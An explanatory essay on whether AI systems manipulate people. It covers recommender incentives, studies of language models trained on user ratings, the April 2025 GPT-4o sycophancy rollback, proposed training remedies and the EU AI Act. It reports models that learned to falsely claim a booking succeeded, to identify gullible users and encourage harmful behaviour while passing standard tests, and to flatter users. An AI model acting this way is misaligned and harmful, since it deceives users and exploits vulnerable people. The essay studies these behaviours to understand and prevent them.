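*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already found that an obvious remedy, training recommenders to maximise only the next click, can fail. The paper calls an incentive *present* when some behaviour would improve a system's performance, *revealed* when the system would tend to learn that behaviour given enough training, and *pursued* when the system behaves that way. In the website example, the incentive to make the householder anxious is present for both recommenders, but it is not revealed for the one that counts only the next click.

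They tested this with a simple game in which an agent could cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a whole point in the next round. They trained agents to value only the current round, so the agents should always have defected. With ordinary training, the agents nearly always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique for tuning a system's settings. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the procedure copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner still optimized only for the current round. In a simulated news service, the same technique made the recommender's predictions more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further.

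They tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner got the benefit of cooperating. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could create the same pressure without any special technique. A company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts a short-sighted recommender, and keeps whichever version earns the most, may be selecting for long-term effects on users. This could happen even if each engineer wants only a more accurate recommender and each version optimizes only for the next click.

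### Thumbs up

Language models can learn from approval as well as clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

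In another setting, simulated users asked a chatbot for therapy-like advice about things such as drug use. When only 2% of them would reward encouragement to do something harmful, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

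The remedies they tried had mixed results. Even drawing 75% of the training data from safety datasets made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant talked people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

It isn't clear whether the trained models were still "blind". When the researchers let one of them write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. Training hadn't rewarded written reasoning, and the model sometimes misread the user's situation to make its justification fit. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and decline to infer from it that the model intended to manipulate. The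 model might have planned around a user's gullibility, or it might have learned a habit that certain descriptions trigger and then made up reasons for it.

These experiments used small models, simulated users and conversations of only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead their raters. More recently, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) partially replicated the experiments, describing similar targeting in a different training set-up that rewarded users' satisfaction. It contrasts this with training that hides the type of user from the model, as is usual for chatbots trained to be empathetic. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart will learn whatever works best on average. Hiding people's traits might therefore keep gullible users from being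 singled out but expose everyone else to a milder form of the same treatment.

### The update that users liked

Something like this happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model sycophantic. Researchers use the word in different ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses it for a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has revealed. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes a broader worry among researchers that training may lead models to put a user's approval ahead of accurate or balanced answers. OpenAI's update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

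OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can tell from the episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

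A sycophantic adviser may affect users in the opposite way to the blind adviser. The householder initially leaned towards gas, so an adviser trained on her approval would probably have told her that gas was a sensible choice. She would have ended the conversation with the same opinion, but more confident in it. This is still influence, though it is easy to overlook because she never changes her mind.

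Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this kind of influence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. People often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective"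 or "honest".

The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so part of the difference may come from its criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also didn't train any models on people's ratings. Their results show that training on ratings would reward sycophancy, which fits OpenAI's account but doesn't prove it.

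### An accident the first time

It would be unfair to accuse a developer of manipulation just for using thumbs-up ratings, because a system may never act on the incentive those ratings create. But that is no defence once a system has learned to act on it, as GPT-4o had.

A more serious objection is Carroll and colleagues' point that a harmful action taken at random during training looks like an accident, even if the system had an incentive to take it. The first householder to see two alarming articles saw them because the recommender was trying out combinations at random. After ten thousand people have used the website, another householder sees the same articles because they made earlier visitors anxious enough to click. Both women may become equally anxious, so a definition based purely on effects has to treat the two cases alike.

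It seems right to treat them differently, though the first householder may still have a complaint, since the company was experimenting on her without telling her. But the example doesn't help excuse the later behaviour. The recommender first tried the alarming articles through random exploration, but it kept showing them because of their effect on people. If visitors stopped reacting to such headlines, further training would stop the recommender from showing them.

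Someone who thinks manipulation requires a plan can still object that the blind adviser influences people systematically but not deliberately. It will use the frightening phrase even with a customer who has just said such phrases make her laugh, whereas a human manipulator would notice that and try something else. On this view, the adviser is more like a badly designed medicine, which can consistently harm thousands of people without doing anything to them in the sense that a manipulator does.

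The comparison with a medicine leaves out where the adviser's phrases came from. Side effects are not normally why a medicine is sold, but the blind adviser's phrases are in use because of how they affect people's minds, which makes them look like phrases a manipulator would have chosen.

### What was training selecting for?

A middle position is that a function a system acquires through selection can stand in for an intention. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, the function of the frightening phrase may be to frighten people, even if nobody meant it to. On Klenk's indifference view, a function can already count as a system's goal, and Pepp and colleagues require only that a behaviour exist partly because of its tendency to influence people.

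To work out what the function is, we need to know how the behaviour earned its reward. The cases above give different answers:

- Williams and colleagues' booking assistant got a thumbs-up because the user believed that it had booked the ticket. The false belief was how the lie earned its reward, so producing that belief was part of the lie's function.
- In a further setting, their simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and it was rewarded because the users changed their minds.
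- The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and they rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. It could earn that reward without changing what they wanted, so any change it caused may have been a by-product.

Sycophancy is the hardest case to classify. People may rate a flattering answer highly simply because agreement is pleasant. If so, training selected the flattery because it pleases people, and the householder's extra confidence in gas is a side effect, like the noise of the heart. But people may also rate the answer highly because it has convinced them that they were right, in which case producing that conviction is part of the flattery's function. Cheng and colleagues found both higher ratings and greater conviction, but their results don't show whether one caused the other. A researcher could investigate by collecting ratings from people who have just heard a good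 case against their own side. If these people enjoyed the flattery and rated it as highly but remained unconvinced, then the high ratings don't require conviction.

Sycophancy would remain a serious problem even if it turned out to be a by-product, but it might not be manipulation in the same sense as the booking assistant's lie.

Survival alone doesn't establish a function either. When population-based training copies a successful learner, it also copies habits that contributed nothing to the learner's success. The blind adviser's phrase might have spread because the version that used it also answered faster. The test that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploitation would help, because it compares the adviser with one that had the same training but couldn't change anyone's preferences. A developer could approximate this by retraining the adviser on customers who had already signed a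 contract for a heat pump or a boiler, and rewarding it for their satisfaction with the explanation. The two rewards would have to be as similar as possible apart from the effect on people's choices, or other differences between them could explain the result.

Influence can pass this test without being objectionable. A website might learn that people who read a clear explanation of tariffs later click on more detailed guides. If it then showed the explanation first for that reason, it would be exploiting user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, though its readers would be better informed. We have a reason to call the influence manipulative only if its function is something like frightening or misleading people.

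With that restriction, it seems reasonable to use function instead of intention to decide whether an adviser's influence is manipulation. A behaviour's function explains why it persists and lets us predict how further training will affect it. But function can't replace intention in deciding whom to blame, because a phrase can acquire a function without anyone being careless.

### Once the developer knows

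Blame depends more on what the developer knew, and that can change while the system is running. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, but its release process included no test for it. Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The effect on users was at least foreseeable by then, though OpenAI's account suggests that the company had not foreseen it.

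By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could tell that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be useful or supportive can have "unintended side effects", and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

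If OpenAI had kept the update running, the side effects would still have been unintended in one sense, but from that Sunday on the company would have foreseen them. It had so many users that it could have been practically certain the model was making some of them more confident in bad decisions.

Whether the effects would also have become *intended* depends on why the company kept the model. If it kept the model because the update was better at other tasks, the influence on users' judgement would have been a foreseen side effect, and the company would have needed a good reason to accept it. If it kept the model because flattered people come back more often, and they come back because the model has convinced them that they are right, it would have been using their conviction as a means of bringing them back. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would have switched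 to a less flattering version that was equally good at everything else, even if some users left.

A developer may also wrongly believe it has solved the problem. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety data could improve a model's scores on standard tests while its harmful behaviour hardly changed. A developer that relied on those scores could make this mistake honestly. That excuse is weaker if the developer knew the tests didn't cover the users most at risk, and weaker still if it chose not to look. After the GPT-4o episode, no developer that trains a chatbot on users' ratings can plausibly say that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

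The developer's discovery doesn't change what the adviser writes. Householders who ask about boilers get the same frightening phrase before and after the discovery, so if the phrase is manipulative afterwards because of how training selected it, it was manipulative before too. Knowledge can make a difference when the phrase got there by accident. If the developer notices that it frightens people into booking and keeps it for that reason, the phrase's effect now explains why it is still there, because the developer has deliberately selected it.

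## Should an AI avoid every change of view it can foresee?

A developer that finds a frightening phrase in its adviser's answers can remove it, but the same training may soon produce another, so the developer needs a general rule about how the adviser may influence people's views. The simplest rule would be to avoid any change the adviser can foresee. Under this rule, the candid adviser couldn't tell the householder what gas costs, because it knows the figures will turn her against gas. It could tell her only things it expected to leave her views unchanged. The rule would also become stricter as the adviser got better at predicting people, so a developer could get round it by building an adviser that predicts badly.

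A ban on only intended changes would let the adviser add a true sentence about carbon monoxide that it expects to terrify her, as long as it didn't intend to terrify her. But it would forbid the adviser to tell her the price of gas, since the adviser intends her to believe the price. It would also forbid teaching, because a teacher intends to change the mind of a pupil who thinks that a third plus a quarter makes two sevenths. Carroll and colleagues point out that the program that orders maths exercises would be more or less useless if it didn't act on its incentive to change what pupils believe.

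Researchers have looked for rules between these extremes. Some rules remove a system's reason for changing particular parts of a person's mind, but allow it to affect those parts by accident. Others limit the changes themselves, whatever the reason for them.

### Taking away the reason

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A developer could hardly list the beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it might be wrong to try. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose not rewarding the system for anything it gains through its effect on the delicate part. In a causal influence model, this means calculating the reward as if no arrow led from the system's decision to the delicate variable.

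They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. Pushing the person into the river earns no points but clears the path, so an ordinary agent does it to get 10 points instead of 1. An agent with a *path-specific objective* scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and then taking the short way therefore scores 0, so this agent takes the long way.

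The same change would stop the selling adviser from slanting its report. In the earlier calculation, its slanted report scored 0.9 and its neutral one 0. If the developer scores both as if the householder still favoured gas, the slanted report gets −0.1, because it risks a complaint and gets no credit for the sale, so the adviser writes the neutral one. The candid adviser's scores never depended on her view, so it still writes the full report, which turns her away from gas.

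The developer has to estimate what the householder's view would have been without the adviser's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted default policy, using a rule of thumb for how such views usually develop, or assuming the view stays as it was at the start. Experiments alone generally can't measure these effects over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions. Simulating a person standing on a path is much easier than simulating a householder thinking about her boiler.

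The method doesn't work for beliefs that the system is supposed to change. If a tutor scores its lessons as if the pupils had learned nothing, every lesson gets the same score, so the scoring doesn't steer the tutor toward clear ones. Someone has to decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. A pupil's grasp of fractions probably isn't delicate, but her opinion of the company that sells the tutor might be. In the householder's case, a developer could protect her choice between gas and a heat pump but not her understanding of running costs.

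A path-specific agent also adapts to whatever state the delicate part of the world is in. In one version of the ice-cream problem, the agent moved at random a tenth of the time. If it knocked the person into the river by chance, it then took the short route and collected the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. It is less attractive when the delicate part is somebody's anxiety. With a path-specific objective, the website that frightened the householder to get a second click would no longer have an incentive to frighten her. But if a news report about a boiler explosion frightened her first, the website would show her alarming articles, because she would be more likely to click on them than on a practical guide.

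### Puzzle boxes and people

Removing the aim makes a system safe only if influence that nobody aims at is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability* and compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They say that stability is hard to prove, although one counterexample can disprove it.

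Their own test was a counterexample. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which people become more interested in whatever topics the recommender shows them. They treated people's preferences as delicate, but allowed the recommender to try to win people's loyalty by serving them well. Removing the incentive to change preferences slowed their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, and they drifted faster when recommendations were more accurate, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

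This also helps explain why Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving the learners between copies of the environment, had failed in the news service. In the new test, the remedy reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

The researchers assumed that people react in this way, so the simulation is evidence about the method and not about people. But real cases are easy to imagine. Farquhar and colleagues mention a user for whom the most interesting content, given his present views, would also radicalise him. A recommender that only tries to interest him will still radicalise him.

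A householder's views on boilers may be less stable than her views on politics. She hears political arguments from people who disagree with one another, but she might discuss heat pumps only once, with one adviser.

### Limiting the change

Preventing accidental harm requires paying attention to the change itself. In earlier work on recommender systems, Carroll and others proposed estimating how people's preferences would have shifted without the recommender, and lowering its reward when their actual preferences depart from that estimate.

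A flat penalty of this kind is the same for both advisers. In the invented figures, the selling adviser gains 0.9 by writing the report that changes the householder's view, and the candid adviser gains 1. A penalty below 0.9 doesn't stop the selling adviser, and one above 1 makes the candid adviser switch to the brief report that leaves out too much. Only a penalty between 0.9 and 1 stops the selling adviser without changing the candid adviser's report, and that range would disappear if the sale became slightly more valuable.

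Another approach penalises only the changes that leave people worse off. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, study changes to people's knowledge or beliefs that a system causes because its objective left them out. A system can cause a false belief without saying anything, for example by moving something while its owner is out. It can cause ignorance by putting things where nobody will find them. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of their examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes and catches the disease.

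In their experiment, a simulated robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a simulated person uses the same kitchen. She can't watch the robot or see inside closed cupboards. The researchers added a term to the robot's reward that measured how well she could expect to do afterwards, given what she could observe. They compared this robot with an ordinary one and with one that wrongly assumed she could see everything. The table shows how many points she lost because of each robot.

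| What happens in the kitchen | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that allows for what she can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks for the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She looks for the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She looks for the dishes, but only in one cupboard | She never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns her of a wet floor, and the robot may knock it over | 10 | 10 | 0 |
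| A cupboard contains expired food, and the robot may leave it open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The successful robot gave up 4 of its own points to put everything back where she would expect it, and 2 to walk round the sign. These are small demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand.

The expired food example is a success, but a troubling one. The robot closed the cupboard because she would otherwise have seen the food, eaten it without noticing that it was out of date, and become ill. It couldn't speak, so hiding the food was the best it could do. An adviser trained the same way, however, would have a reason to leave out a true warning about carbon monoxide if it expected her fear to make her choose badly. It would also have a reason to leave her with a convenient false belief. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly penalize false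 beliefs, and they suggest that future systems model people's beliefs explicitly.

Max Harms, who works on AI that accepts correction from the people in charge of it, suggested a blunter rule in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). It would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values, compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offered it as a stopgap because he didn't know how to define the difference between good and bad changes. He admitted that it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

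Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that the rule covers only what someone values for its own sake, not their plans. Under this rule, the AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change where they went, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about pigs. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated the problem.

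With this clarification, the candid adviser can give its figures. The householder values warmth, quiet and money, and learning the price of gas only changes her view of how to get them. But if an accurate paragraph about emissions makes her care about the climate for the first time, then under the rule, that counts against the adviser, even if she is glad to have read it. The rule might be a sensible default for an adviser she asked only about heating, but it would be strange for an AI that discusses books or ethics with people who want to discuss them.

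### Compared with what?

Rules like these need a baseline for comparison, just as judgements of harm do. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues mention random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If people would have become more polarised without the system, penalising it for departing from that baseline would discourage it from making them less polarised. Similarly, without an adviser, a householder might have believed a neighbour who told her that heat pumps don't work in winter.

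Klassen and colleagues describe an option in which the robot loses reward if it leaves the person with worse prospects than she had at the start, and gains none for improving them. This avoids rewarding a system for meddling, but it would also give an adviser no reason to leave anyone better informed.

Byrnes considers comparing people's views with what they would conclude on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be counselling someone if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. He wonders whether unlimited time would drive people mad, and how many would reach true beliefs. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract. In the heating case, a modest version seems more practical. We could ask what the householder would think after reading her bills and a surveyor's report, and a company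 could test this by giving some customers both.

A reply to Byrnes's post describes another proposal, in which the AI acts only if the person's possible future selves, including those who would exist if it had acted differently, would approve on the whole. An advertisement might be so persuasive that everybody who saw it approved of it, but most of the possible future selves wouldn't have seen it and would object to its effects. A company could do something similar by asking householders who had read other reports what they thought of the slanted one. This would use several baselines instead of one, but the company would still have to choose which other reports to include and how to weigh the answers.

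### Explaining something difficult

Byrnes sees a serious flaw in making a very capable AI indifferent to what people end up wanting or believing, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to check that people have understood it. He wants a very capable AI to discover important truths and explain them, and he doubts that it could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. He has in mind something like a blunt, nerdy person who notices that someone is confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation.

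The householder may be sure that a heat pump can't draw heat from freezing air, because she thinks freezing air has no heat in it. An indifferent adviser would correct her once and move on. To help her, the adviser has to notice that she doesn't believe the correction, and perhaps explain that heat flows from the air into the pump's fluid because the fluid is even colder. The adviser is then trying to change her mind, and foresees that she will probably like heat pumps more as a result.

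One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for a particular conclusion. If someone understands an argument but dismisses it, even out of prejudice, the AI doesn't try to overcome the prejudice. The candid adviser already behaves this way, since it stops once the householder understands the running costs correctly. A developer could combine this idea with a path-specific objective by rewarding the adviser for the householder's understanding but not for her choice.

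But Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled. Suppose the householder has three misconceptions that favour gas and two that favour heat pumps. An adviser selling heat pumps can correct only the first three, improving her understanding each time, and still make the sale. So aiming at understanding is a safeguard only if the adviser chooses what to explain by how much it matters to her decision, whichever option it favours. A company could check this by comparing the misconceptions that many customers started with to the ones its adviser corrected.

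Another commenter observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand. That aim therefore does not protect people from an adviser that is wrong, though people who understand an argument may be better able to find the mistake in it.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to check whether the result depends on the listener. If an AI is manipulating people towards a particular answer, we can predict where a conversation will end without knowing who is taking part, whereas if it is counselling them, we need to know something about them. This is a useful sign, but, as its proposer recognised, good advice can also lead different people to the same answer. For example, on an estate where every house suits a heat pump, the candid adviser's conversations would mostly end the same way.

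### Is there a difference to find?

Byrnes also doubts that anyone could define the difference between counsel and manipulation precisely enough to build it into an AI. He thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on picturing free will as a cause with no causes of its own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. But all of Ahmed's choices have causes, including those he is proud of. As an AI gets better at predicting him, it will have less use for this picture of free will.

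People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. According to Byrnes, most people who become good at swaying others keep doing it but think of it as something nicer than manipulation, which is why there are books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He fears that an AI with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation would do the same. It might gradually shift people's norms towards its goal and regard every step as helpful advice.

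Several commenters thought this was too pessimistic. One described deception without mentioning free will, as saying something false or incomplete that predictably gives the listener false beliefs, which the listener then acts on in a way that suits the speaker. Byrnes answered that a good definition of manipulation might exist, but doesn't have to. He is sure that socks are real even though he can't define them mathematically, but he isn't sure that "manipulation" refers to anything as definite. Others replied that some cases are clear, and that humans can judge the rest.

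For an adviser that sells heat pumps, many cases are clear. Whether a countdown clock is fake doesn't depend on our view of free will, and we can find out whether it would still produce bookings if people knew it was fake. Byrnes's worry seems much stronger for an AI that has to apply the concept of manipulation to its own behaviour, has a goal that conflicts with it, and is more capable than the people checking it. He was writing about future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, and he declined to say whether his arguments apply to language models.

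### Two forecasts that would both come true

An AI asked certain questions will influence people whatever it does, and if it understands this, it has to choose how. Suppose a town council asks an AI what share of local homes will have heat pumps in five years, and installers read the forecast before deciding whether to open a branch there. If the forecast is 50% or more, they come, prices fall, and 70% of homes switch. If it is lower, they stay away and only 20% switch. If the AI publishes nothing, a few installers come anyway and 40% switch.

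| Published forecast | What happens | Is the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% switch | Yes |
| 40% | 20% switch | No |
| 70% | 70% switch | Yes |
| None | 40% switch | – |

An AI that knows nothing about its effect on installers might publish 40%, find that it was wrong, and publish 20% the next time. The second forecast would be right, and nobody would have chosen a town with few heat pumps. Once the AI can foresee all four results, publishing 20% means choosing that town over one with many heat pumps. It can't use honesty to decide between them, because 70% would be just as accurate. Silence has consequences too, and the AI can't truthfully publish 40%, the result that would occur without it, because publishing that forecast would make it wrong.

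Training the AI for accuracy wouldn't make it neutral. If the number of heat pumps were slightly easier to predict in a town full of installers, that alone would give the AI an incentive to publish 70%. A developer could remove this incentive by scoring each forecast against what would have happened if nobody had read it, much as a path-specific objective would. But the AI would then publish 40%, and the forecast would be false.

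The AI could do better by giving the council the whole table. This would also have effects, since installers who see the table might all come because they expect the others to. But the council would know it had a decision to make and could make it openly, perhaps by offering installers a guarantee. If the council insisted on a single number, the AI could at least ask whether it wanted to know what would happen with or without the forecast.

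### Asking first

When an AI can't avoid influencing someone, it can sometimes ask permission. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, and a commenter under Byrnes's post gave therapy and life coaching as examples. Another replied that many people agree to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. Someone who consents is predicting that she will be glad of changes she hasn't yet experienced, and she isn't agreeing to everything the coach might do.

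So it matters what she consented to. One proposal in the same discussion was that an AI need only be honest when it improves someone's predictions, but needs explicit permission to change their preferences. The person who proposed this would probably agree to be made to enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first. When the householder asks about heating, she permits the AI to correct her figures, but not to make her care less about noise, even if she would be happier with a heat pump afterwards.

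Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about a change both before and after it happens. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take account of their answers, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Later approval alone is weak evidence because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but platforms often profit from ignoring the answer.

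Disclosure can help where asking permission isn't practical. One commenter imagined an AI that helps a company write the rules for its future models and thinks one rule may work badly. It could steer the staff towards a different rule by how it presents the options. The commenter would rather it left a note explaining its concern with arguments a human can follow. The AI would still be trying to change people's minds, but they could examine its reasons and reject them. The heating adviser could likewise tell the householder that most people who see these figures decide against gas, mainly because of running costs.

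That sentence would have some influence too, because people often like to do what most others do. The adviser could give the reason and leave out the prediction unless she asked for it. With carbon monoxide, it could ask whether she wanted the safety details now or later, as long as none of them were urgent. If her boiler might be leaking, the adviser should tell her at once, even if it expects to frighten her.

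## What do laws, developers' rules and safety tests require: intent, technique or effect?

A developer that asks people's permission before influencing them, and explains its adviser's reasons to them, is probably doing more than the law requires. Legislators have had to write rules about manipulation before anyone agreed on what it is. Some rules depend on intent, some on technique, and some on the effect on the person. The broadest, in the European Union's AI Act, combines all three.

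### "Purposefully", with or without a purpose

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

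The wording seems to contradict itself, since "purposefully" suggests that intent is required and "or the effect" suggests that it isn't. The original proposal did not mention effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators added the reference so that the ban would not be limited to systems intended to modify behaviour.

One way to reconcile the two phrases is to apply them to different things. A company might intend to use a manipulative technique, to distort people's decisions, or to harm them. "Purposefully" describes the technique, while "the objective, or the effect" describes the distortion. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of itself, states that the company doesn't need to have intended any harm. So a company that deliberately put a fake deadline on its booking page could break the rule even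 if it hoped every customer would be happy with their heat pump.

On that reading, somebody still has to choose the technique on purpose. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* remove this requirement. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and they say the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. For example, a system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn that manipulating people is a good way to get high ratings from them. The blind adviser could therefore count as "purposefully" manipulative, though few people would expect the word to cover it.

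The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which the word "purposefully" doesn't apply. A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that sometimes generates false information may still fall outside the ban, particularly if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas like health and elections.

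All this is the Commission's interpretation of the law. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The court could decide that "purposefully" requires more than the Commission says it does.

### A rule about carelessness

The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". This resembles the distinction Carroll and colleagues drew between a harmful accident and a systematic pattern, but the exception applies only if the *provider*, the company that put the system on the market, has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

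This condition is an odd way to define a purposeful technique. The company's precautions don't determine whether a phrase came up by chance or was kept because it frightened people. The condition makes more sense as a rule about negligence, under which a company that has taken reasonable care isn't punished for an occasional bad answer.

Other parts of the guidelines support that interpretation. Under them, authorities should consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. In one example, a chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and have a heart attack, and took no adequate precautions, it has broken the rule even if it intended no harm. But a provider isn't expected to foresee that a user will become depressed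 because of events in his own life.

Recital 29 frames this last exception in terms of intention, stating that "it may not be possible to assume" an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't control or foresee. This could mean that authorities may assume intention in other cases. That would be close to the old English rule about what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which Parliament reversed in 1967. But this reading matters little in practice, because a distorting effect is enough even without intention.

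None of this makes a foreseeable change of view unlawful. The candid adviser's effect on the householder is predictable, but the adviser uses no forbidden technique. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", described as giving people relevant and accurate information, being open about the system's objectives, and helping people to evaluate what they hear. Consent can also matter. In the Commission's view, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees.

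### How much distortion and how much harm

The ban excludes minor effects on behaviour, and this exclusion could matter a lot for influence that works on few people at a time. Authorities normally have to consider how a technique would affect the average member of the group it reaches, but they can consider its effect on particular people if the system tailors what it writes to each of them.

This test is hard to apply to the frightening phrase that raised bookings from 5 to 6 in every 100 customers. The average customer wouldn't book with or without the phrase, but a company with a million customers would gain 10,000 bookings from people who wouldn't otherwise have booked. The guidelines borrow the idea of an average person from EU consumer law, where it isn't a statistical test, so an authority wouldn't have to prove that a fixed share of customers had changed their minds. But it would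 still have to decide whether a phrase that doesn't change most people's decisions appreciably impairs anyone's.

The requirement of significant harm excludes even more. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. It considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Most of the philosophers' definitions would probably count that chatbot as manipulative. A householder who buys a good heat pump because of a fake deadline may not have suffered significant harm either.

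She would probably get more help from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law that has no such threshold. A practice need only be likely to affect the average consumer's decision, whether or not it affected hers. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. That could cover a sales pitch made up entirely of accounts of real gas explosions.

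### Whose objective?

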